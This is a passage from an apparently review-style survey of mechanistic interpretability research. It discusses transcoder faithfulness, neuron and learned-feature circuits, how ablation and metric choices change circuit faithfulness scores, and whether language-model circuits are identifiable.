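Unlike an SAE, which describes a model's activations, a transcoder replaces one of the model's computations. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that this creates a new risk. A transcoder can have readable features and accurate outputs but reach those outputs by different steps from the model's, much as two sorting algorithms can return the same list. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the steps to match too.

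Olah demonstrates the problem with a network that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate. It uses two neurons per coordinate:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

When the training inputs are random, a transcoder finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, account for 5 per cent of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that contributes

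$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. Olah calls this a datapoint feature, because it is active on $p$ and produces the right answer for $p$. It is false as a description of the network, which has no special mechanism for $p$ and treats each coordinate separately.

The transcoder learns the datapoint feature because of the sparsity penalty. Handling $p$ the way the network does takes three active features, one for each nonzero coordinate, but the datapoint feature handles it with one. This saving matters only if $p$ is common enough in the training data. In Olah's experiments, the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty determined whether datapoint features formed.

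The mismatch appears when someone changes the input slightly. Take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ (these values are invented), and suppose that only the datapoint feature is active near $p$. The first three coordinates are then:

| Input | Output of the network | Output of the transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

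The two agree perfectly on $p$, but a researcher who relied on the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second and third outputs depend on the first input. The error nodes of an attribution graph would not reveal this mistake, because the transcoder has no error on $p$.

Olah suggests a partial remedy called Jacobian matching. The Jacobian $J$ of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At $p$, raising one of the first three inputs changes only the corresponding output of the network, but it changes all three outputs of the transcoder. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the difference:

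$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{Transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two tables. Computing the full tables would take a lot of compute, so Olah multiplies each by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly wrong.

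A transcoder might match the Jacobian artificially by learning features that have large weights but are barely active, since these change the Jacobian a lot with little effect on sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable in a network with superposition. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian will include traces of those other things, which a simple explanation should leave out.

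Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to hold its claims with low confidence. The risk may also be smaller in practice than the example suggests. A transcoder has to match the model's state after every MLP block, which leaves less room for a different method than matching only the final answer would. The toy model shows that a false mechanism can arise, but not how often this happens in language models.

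### Returning to neurons

A circuit made of neurons avoids these problems in its nodes, which are parts of the model, so there is nothing extra to train and no reconstruction error. Researchers mostly turned away from neurons because so many are polysemantic and because neuron circuits seemed to need far more nodes, as in the comparison by Marks and colleagues.

Arora and colleagues found that much of this difference depends on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the word for any single coordinate of the model's activations, including those of an MLP block's output. Arora and colleagues used it for an activation after the nonlinearity and before the output projection, which is also what it means here. In Llama-3.1-8B, one such neuron adds to as many as 4,096 output coordinates. A circuit whose nodes are output coordinates may therefore need many of them to represent one neuron's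 effect.

Arora and colleagues repeated the subject-verb agreement experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. When they used integrated gradients for attribution, circuits built from the activations before the output projection were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP outputs. SAE features still did somewhat better than these activations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers switched to RelP. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour.

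This is strong evidence that a neuron circuit can be small, but a circuit of 200 neurons is still not a simple explanation. When Arora and colleagues also pruned the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. The circuits also do not explain the attention heads, and the completeness test could miss backup neurons, as in the three-head example.

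They also looked for the Dallas circuit in the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their method selected 257 neurons for the prompt. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions, which fell into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

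Arora and colleagues then tested one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions in their dataset. In most cases, changing this neuron alone could switch the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

The same steps thus appear in two models and with two kinds of unit, which makes it less likely that the "Texas" step in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a by-product of the CLT. But Arora and colleagues already knew which steps they were looking for. They chose the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions, and their explanation leaves out the other 234. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

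### Neuron communities

These studies all start from a task that a person has chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) started from the neurons instead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million varied prompts and recorded the five neurons in each layer with the highest attribution scores at the last token. They linked neurons that appeared together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into communities of at most 128.

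To test the communities, they used another 10 million prompts and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, using KL divergence. A community explains part of a prediction if it passes three tests in some set of layers:

| Test | What the researchers ablate in those layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The community is necessary | The community | At least 0.7 |
| The layers are necessary | All MLP neurons | At least 0.7 |
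| The community is sufficient | All MLP neurons outside the community | At most 0.2 |

The researchers include the second test because any community would seem sufficient in layers that the model doesn't need. In the second and third tests, they leave running a few neurons that rank highly on more than a fifth of all prompts.

One community has six neurons in six layers and, after "an", promotes words that start with a vowel. On prompts ending in "an", ablating these six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the six plus four of the always-running ones, gave a median KL divergence of 0.053.

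The six neurons partly substitute for one another, like A and B in the OR network. Removing any one of them from the community made almost no difference, even though the strongest could recover most of the effect alone. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3 per cent of the prompts, and the contribution of twelve or more layers on 3.3 per cent. A random baseline reached about 3 per cent for a single layer. The baseline may be that high because the researchers try many sets of layers for each community, so each community has many chances to pass.

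Even when a community passes, the explanation covers only the MLP neurons in the chosen layers at the last token. Most of the communities are also simple. A language model classified 42.3 per cent of them as completing common phrases and 3.7 per cent as retrieving information or computing something. Shilov and colleagues point out that frequent behaviours are easier for their method to find. The method may also miss some groups, so 10.3 per cent is not an upper limit on how much of the model a few neurons can explain.

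### Models trained to be sparse

Researchers can train a model that is more likely to have small circuits, instead of searching for them in an ordinary model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. On simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. However, a model with fewer nonzero weights is generally less capable, and the researchers found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

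*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the activations rather than the weights. Its five-layer model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each token can contribute to the output.

This made the neurons much easier to describe. A language model labelled each neuron, then used the label to predict whether the neuron would be active on new texts. Its predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing.

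The circuits were small too. The model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat" at a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons alone preserved 95 per cent of that probability, and ablating them cut it to about a fifth. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 other prompts. For 14 of these, they reached the same level with at most 50 neurons, and the median circuit had 12. They fitted each circuit to a single prompt, so these numbers are not directly comparable with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for a whole task.

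A small circuit in such a model also doesn't mean that an ordinary model contains an equally small one. Sparse training changes how the model computes, and the five-layer model mostly learned surface patterns and simple story conventions. That model is mainly useful as a test case, because its MLP output is a sum of a few known neurons' outputs, so researchers can check whether an SAE or a transcoder finds those neurons.

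Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on one MLP block, with dictionaries of exactly the right size and sparsity. For each real neuron, they found the learned feature with the most similar output direction. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.709 for the transcoder (about 45 degrees) and 0.465 for the SAE (about 62 degrees).

In this model, learning to imitate the computation thus recovered the real units better than learning to reconstruct its output. This counts in favour of transcoders, despite Olah's concern, but an angle of 45 degrees is still far from the true direction. The SAE's result is worse than it may appear, because the output really was a sparse sum of 8,192 fixed directions that the SAE could have learned. It reconstructed the output fairly accurately with different directions instead.

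A second experiment gives a reason to keep looking for learned features in ordinary models. The researchers trained an ordinary MLP block with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse block. Each sparse neuron typically corresponded mainly to about 20 ordinary neurons, and each ordinary neuron drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One ordinary neuron combined sparse neurons related to body parts, to verbs after "they" and to expressions of time. If ordinary training compresses a model's features in a similar way, single neurons will not be the most natural units.

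### What learned features still offer

People rated learned features as more interpretable than neurons in Marks and colleagues' study, and Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same for models that classify images in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. In the image study, circuits made of features also had average faithfulness scores of 82 to 94 per cent, compared with 32 to 61 per cent for circuits made of neurons. But Kim and colleagues work on the residual stream, where there is no particular reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful, so their comparison, like the one by Marks and colleagues, provides little evidence about neurons inside MLP blocks.

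Readable nodes can be useful even when the circuit is incomplete. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. A person then inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent. A comparison using neurons reached only 41.5 per cent, though it again used the looser definition of a neuron.

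The size of learned-feature dictionaries is a drawback, since two dictionaries of 10,000 features each have 100 million possible connections between them. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, reduce the computation by recording the activations once and using sparse regression to find which earlier features predict which later ones. They aim to recover the overall structure of the dependencies rather than the exact effect of each connection. Since the regression uses only recorded activations, a researcher still has to intervene to test the links it finds.

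For MLP blocks, the evidence favours starting with neurons, since they can give equally small circuits. Arora and colleagues argue that anyone proposing a new kind of dictionary should compare it with neurons, and Ameisen and colleagues say that their method would work with neurons in place of CLT features. A learned feature is worth the extra error if it makes the circuit clearly easier to understand or predicts intervention results that neurons don't. The residual stream and attention outputs have no equivalent of an MLP neuron, so a circuit that needs units smaller than a whole head still depends on learned directions in those places.

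## How far does a faithfulness score depend on the analyst's choices?

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness score, whether its nodes are heads, neurons or learned features. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, for example, recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. This number depends on the test as well as the circuit, because a researcher has to make at least seven choices before computing it.

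| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Type of ablation | Zero, mean, resampling or a learned constant |
| Corrupted input | A prompt with other names or facts, or random noise added to the embeddings |
| Metric | Logit difference, probability, KL divergence or share of right answers |
| Nodes or edges | Ablate whole components outside the circuit, or every connection outside it |
| Token positions | Treat all positions alike, or keep each part only where the circuit uses it |
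| Averaging | Average over prompts and then divide, or divide for each prompt and then average |
| Circuit size | Any cut-off on the number of edges or on their scores |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

### One circuit, four scores

Suppose a model chooses between "Rome" and "Paris", and its logit difference is the sum of the contributions from the circuit and the rest of the model. With invented numbers, the circuit contributes 3 and the rest contributes 1 on a prompt about the Colosseum. On a prompt about the Trevi Fountain, the circuit contributes 1.5 and the rest contributes -0.5. Each corrupted prompt names a landmark in Paris instead, which reverses the sign of every contribution.

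To test the circuit, a researcher keeps its contribution and replaces that of the rest of the model. Resampling uses the replaced part's value on the corrupted prompt, which is −1 for the Colosseum and 0.5 for the Trevi Fountain. Mean ablation uses its average over the original and corrupted prompts, which is 0.

| | Colosseum | Trevi Fountain | Average | Score if averaged first | Score if divided first |
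|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Circuit, mean ablation | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 90% | 112.5% |
| Circuit, resampling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 80% | 125% |

The same circuit scores anywhere from 80 to 125 per cent, depending on the ablation and the averaging method. The averaging method also determines which ablation gives the higher score. Most of this variation comes from the Trevi Fountain prompt, where the model's own logit difference is only 1, so an error of half a point counts as 50 per cent.

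These scores divide by the full model's logit difference alone. The formula given earlier first subtracts the score of the fully ablated model, which is 0 under mean ablation and −2.5 under resampling. With this correction, both ablations give 90 per cent if the researcher averages first and 112.5 per cent if not. The two ablations agree only because the contributions here are additive. In a real model the parts interact, so the ablations can still disagree after the correction.

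### The indirect object circuit under other tests

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. This method keeps every connection between the circuit's heads, including those they never claimed were part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges and took the circuit's token positions into account, the median score was well over 100 per cent. They find this concerning because this test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed.

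Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for the test on heads. Scores were also lower when the test did not distinguish between token positions. Using more prompts to compute the mean raised the score.

The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

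*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) looks at prompts that the model gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the indirect object circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduces only 15.2 per cent of the model's errors. On most of the remaining prompts, it gives the right name. This share also depends on the method and task. A circuit of 6,498 edges from EAP-IG reproduced 51.4 per cent of the errors under resampling. On a task of completing a Python function's documentation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4 per cent under mean ablation.

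### The ablation helps define the task

Even when a model's algorithm is known, it can be unclear which ablation is right. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Like the constant unit C in the OR network, this edge seems essential under zero ablation but unnecessary under resampling.

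Conmy and colleagues treated the circuit for zero ablation as the correct one, but their three search algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues compared edge-based versions of the same algorithms with the circuit for resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

Two different circuits can both be correct even when the program is known, so the researcher has to decide which question to ask. For indirect objects, the researcher can use mean ablation to find the parts that choose between the names, taking for granted that the model outputs a name, or zero ablation to also find the parts that make it output a name at all.

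Resampling can also push the model towards a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model, it still got about 33 per cent of answers right under mean ablation, as it would by guessing. Under resampling it got none right, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from another sport. The circuit also scored zero under resampling. A circuit's score can therefore mislead unless the fully ablated model's score is reported with it. These results don't refute the original study of the circuit, which aimed only to find where recall takes place.

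### Corrupted inputs and metrics

The same choices also affect which parts researchers find. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words, and replacing those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

Earlier work using noise had located factual recall in the early and middle MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise but no noticeable peak with word replacement. Across their settings, the highest value with noise was two to five times the highest with replacement. The two methods also picked out different heads for indirect objects, and neither detected more than one of the three name movers.

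Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words rather than adding noise, because noise can put the model into states that it never normally reaches. Their tentative evidence is a head that normally helps by detecting the repeated name. With noise, this head largely stopped attending to the name's first occurrence, and it appeared to harm performance on two of the three metrics. They also recommend measuring the logit difference rather than probability, because probability can miss heads that lower the right answer's score.

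### Optimal ablation

An ablation can do damage in two ways. Replacing an activation from a prompt about the Colosseum with one from a prompt about the Louvre deletes the information about Italy, but it also inserts false information about France. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects deletion and spoofing, and argue that a measure of importance should count only the deletion. They replace the component's activation with the constant

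$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M_a(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far this is from the normal output. Researchers find $a^*$ by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than the constant $a^*$. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from a random prompt all insert values that don't depend on the current prompt. Their expected damage is an average over the values they might insert, which can't be lower than the damage from the best single value. Any damage beyond that caused by $a^*$ must come from spoofing, because $a^*$ also contains no information about the prompt.

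For the median component on the indirect object task, optimal ablation did 33 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 11 per cent as much as zero ablation. This suggests that much of the damage measured with the older methods comes from spoofing.

Optimal ablation is a principled way to measure how well the model could do without information from a component. It doesn't settle what belongs to the task, because the constant can still supply anything that all the prompts have in common. The result also depends on how researchers apply it. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues learn a constant for each component separately, then reuse these constants when searching for circuits. The best constant for ablating one head alone may not be the best when hundreds of other components are ablated too.

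### Overlap is no substitute

Hanna and colleagues, who objected to judging circuits by their overlap with published ones, also ran circuits for one task on other tasks. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit. Across pairs of tasks, node overlap correlated with faithfulness at 0.86.

That correlation comes largely from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. In between, overlap is a poor predictor of how well one circuit performs the other's task. For example, the circuits for naming the country after "Tirana, the capital of" and the category after "diamonds, and other" have a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit recovers 61 per cent of the behaviour on the capital task, but the capital circuit recovers only 20 per cent on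 the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results. The category circuit is much larger, which probably helps it on other tasks. The index also counts all edges equally, although some, such as the one from the embedding to the first MLP block, matter far more than others.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A score such as 87 per cent is hard to interpret without a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned the usual claims about circuits into five statistical tests. They applied the tests to published circuits for indirect objects, the later-year task, the Python documentation task and induction (continuing a sequence that has appeared before).

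| Test | Null hypothesis | Published circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit outscores the model with a probability within 0.1 of one half | None |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the score of what remains is independent of the full model's score | Induction |
| Minimality | For each edge, removing it changes the score more than removing a random added edge does, over 90 per cent of the time | Induction, and possibly documentation |
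| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90 per cent of the time | All four, against random circuits of limited size |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one at most 90 per cent of the time | All four against random circuits from outside the circuit, and all but documentation against random circuits from the whole model |

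A circuit passes the tests for sufficiency and partial necessity if the null hypothesis is rejected, but passes those for equivalence, independence and minimality if it isn't. Passing one of the last three is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a test with too little data may fail to reject a false hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often this happens. Two circuits in compiled models passed all three, as they should. The documentation circuit is minimal according to the paper's main text but not according to its appendix.

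The equivalence test is very strict, since a circuit that always fell 0.01 short of the model would fail it completely. The failures on minimality are more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit and about a fifth of the edges of the indirect object circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

Even so, the indirect object and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. The other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent of the edges.

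The choice of ablation method also affected these tests. Ablating the indirect object or later-year circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model with resampling, but not with zero ablation. The induction circuit, which did best overall, was tested with zero ablation, whereas the tests on the other published circuits used resampling. Its lead may therefore be partly due to the ablation method.

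### Varying all the choices together

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, an August preprint, Mahale (2026) asked how often two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about one model. This matters in practice because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. Mahale studied the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and varied seven analysis choices in combination, taking every option from published software or research.

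A fixed program summarised each circuit in a short statement of whether the behaviour was mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. Two randomly chosen combinations of options gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The last column below gives this percentage when both combinations use the same option for one choice.

| Choice | Options | Different statements if both analysts agree on it |
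|---|---|---|
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective used to score edges | 7, of which 6 ran | 70.2% |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corrupted input | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

No single choice accounts for the disagreement. The most common conclusion, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1 per cent of the combinations of choices. The second most common, a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5 per cent. Mahale had decided in advance that a conclusion would need to come from at least 80 per cent of the combinations to be reliable enough for official documentation.

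Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the conclusion about layers still differed 27.1 per cent of the time. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2 per cent of the time, so the search finds something real, but not enough to locate the circuit reliably.

The median pair of circuits had an edge overlap of only 4 per cent, which is also partly due to differences in circuit size. If a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside one of 10,000, their Jaccard index is 0.1 per cent, and circuits of these two sizes make up 60 per cent of Mahale's sample.

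Different circuits might still be interchangeable if they do the same thing, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues. To test this, Mahale compared which prompts each pair of circuits got right. They agreed on 60.3 per cent of prompts, but two unrelated circuits that are each right 70 per cent of the time will agree on 58 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. It was 0.015, so the circuits were not interchangeable on this measure.

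The low agreement between the smallest circuits should be read with care, because they were right on only about half the prompts. Circuits that do no better than guessing can hardly agree more than chance would predict, and few analysts would offer one as an explanation. The low agreement is harder to dismiss for larger circuits, where kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95 per cent.

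The study covers one model and one task. More than half of the 15,840 combinations that ran produced no circuit, and a single metric accounts for 52 per cent of those that did. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the work on Pythia-160M but had not carried it out when the preprint appeared.

### Sampling error

Some of this disagreement may come from using too few prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. In GPT-2 small, they patched every edge on each prompt and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to effects that already vary.

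They then drew 100 new samples from each set of prompts, with repeats allowed, and used each sample to search for a circuit. Over three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 edges means about 72 shared edges. With paraphrased prompts, the average was 0.799, or about 89 shared edges.

The search settings mattered more. For the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, six of the seven settings produced circuits that disagreed with the model on about 20 per cent of prompts, so error rate is no basis for choosing among them. But the overlap of these six circuits with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1.

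Méloux and colleagues point out that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct, since more data or better estimates might reduce it. Their index also treats all edges equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by edges that appear in only some of the circuits.

### Stated protocols and error bars

Most of these researchers ask for better reporting, and their studies do not refute circuits. Miller and colleagues want researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to report the worst case as well as the average. Méloux and colleagues ask for repeated searches on resampled prompts. Mahale asks analysts to list the defensible options and report what share of them support the conclusion. Arora and colleagues already describe part of their procedure for neuron circuits. They state that they use mean ablation, subtract the fully ablated model's score and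 average before dividing, so readers know what their percentages mean.

This reply works well for differences that come from sampling or from asking different questions. It is less reassuring when reasonable methods place the same behaviour in different layers, because an error bar that reflected their disagreement would be too wide to show where the circuit is.

Some choices have principled answers. A claim about edges must be tested on edges, and a claim about particular token positions must be tested at those positions. Replacing words with similar ones is safer than adding noise. The type of ablation should depend on the question, as the compiled model showed. Averaging before dividing keeps a few prompts with tiny logit differences from dominating the score, but researchers should still report the spread. The choice of metric is partly settled, since the logit difference suits a choice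 between two answers and KL divergence suits changes in the whole output.

Researchers still set the circuit's size and the passing score by convention. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that recover at least 85 per cent of the model's performance with 1 to 2 per cent of its edges, Shi and colleagues use a 90 per cent threshold in their comparisons with random circuits, and Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for a stable circuit. Rankings by faithfulness can also be wrong when the circuits are the same size. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares equal-sized circuits from the same search method and finds that the worse one can score higher, and that changing the ablation can change which one scores higher.

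## Does a behaviour have one circuit or many?

Better reporting makes circuits easier to compare, but it can't establish which one is right if several explain a behaviour equally well. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to circuits. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria researchers have set.

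### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each possible subgraph with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right output.

They then tried to read each of these circuits as a set of logic gates. For each neuron, they looked for a cut-off that divides its activations into 0s and 1s, and checked which gate the result matches. Suppose a neuron simply adds its two inputs (an invented case):

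| Inputs | Activation | Label with a cut-off of 0.5 | Label with a cut-off of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The lower cut-off makes the neuron an OR gate and the higher one makes it an AND gate. Both labels fit the activations, but choosing one limits which labels fit the later neurons. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

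Looking in the network for a given algorithm gave no unique answer either. One can compute XOR as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues changed intermediate values in each algorithm, made the matching changes in the network and compared the outputs. The outputs always agreed for both algorithms, and there were 159 ways of matching the algorithms to the neurons.

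As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

These counts probably overstate how many different computations there are. The neuron in the table has three levels of activation, so neither label fully describes it. A researcher who called it a sum would need only one description. The 85 circuits don't depend on labels, but a perfect circuit with a harmless extra edge counts as a second perfect circuit.

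Asking for a minimal circuit doesn't always solve this. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a circuit of three nodes that fails if any one of them is removed, yet works if only the first remains. This can happen when the other two nodes cancel out. If they add 5 and −5 to the output, removing just one shifts the output by 5, while removing both leaves it unchanged.

### Two subgraphs for indirect objects

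Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for a second one that differs from the first. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for GPT-2 small by extending DiscoGP, a learned-mask method from *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024). DiscoGP sets every edge outside the circuit to zero instead of patching it, because Yu and colleagues think that patched activations often still carry information about the original prompt. Chen and colleagues use the term "sheaf" for a subgraph that can do the task with all other edges set to zero.

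Their search minimises a weighted sum of four terms. The fidelity term rewards the right answer and the sparsity term penalises extra edges. The completeness term trains the complement, meaning the model without the subgraph, to give all the possible answers equal probability. Chen and colleagues added a term for overlap with earlier results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

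Here $E$ is the set of all edges and $R$ is the set that earlier searches selected. The number $\sigma(l_e)$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the new search becomes more likely to keep edge $e$, so reusing an edge incurs a penalty.

On indirect object identification, they found these two subgraphs:

| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy on its own | 100% | 100% |
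| Accuracy of its complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one. A and B share 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the edges in either. On the other eight benchmark tasks, the overlap was between 5.1 and 11 per cent, and every subgraph was right at least 91 per cent of the time.

Two random subgraphs the size of A and B would share only about 46 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. A and B share twice as many, despite the penalty, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. Without the penalty, the results of two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5 per cent. The search thus tends to select certain edges, but it can avoid many of them without losing accuracy. A and B also share many components, with a node overlap of 64.2 per cent, so they differ mainly in how those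 components connect.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The subgraphs averaged 929 edges and 99.6 per cent accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all of them, compared with 20 edges without the penalty. They take this as evidence against a common core, but even four random subgraphs of this size would share only about 0.02 edges on average, so 11 edges shared by all 20 look very much like a core. Those 11 edges alone give the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time. In an appendix, they suggest that the shared edges may be "essentially indispensable components" and that the extra ones may be noise.

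### The three-edge subgraph

Chen and colleagues extracted three of the 11 edges that reach 86.7 per cent accuracy on their own. They form a chain from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, then to the value input of one attention head, and then to the output.

Chen and colleagues conclude that no edge is indispensable, although this chain seemed necessary at first. Removing its three edges from the earlier subgraphs cut their average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, and a search that could not use those edges never found a subgraph with more than 80 per cent accuracy. But when the team separated the prompts by the order of the names, the search found accurate subgraphs for each order without any of the three edges.

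Separating the prompts makes the task easier, though. In sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is always the name that came first, and when the first two names are swapped, it is always the one that came second. A subgraph could therefore succeed by copying the name from a fixed position, without detecting which name is repeated. The result does not show that a model can find the repeated name without these edges.

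The chain may also work quite differently from the intact model. Its attention head, number 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), is one of Wang and colleagues' two negative name movers, which normally attend to "Mary" and lower that name's score. In the three-edge subgraph, the inputs that determine where the head attends are zero, so it probably attends equally to every word. It would then lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" only once, and this would leave "Mary" ahead.

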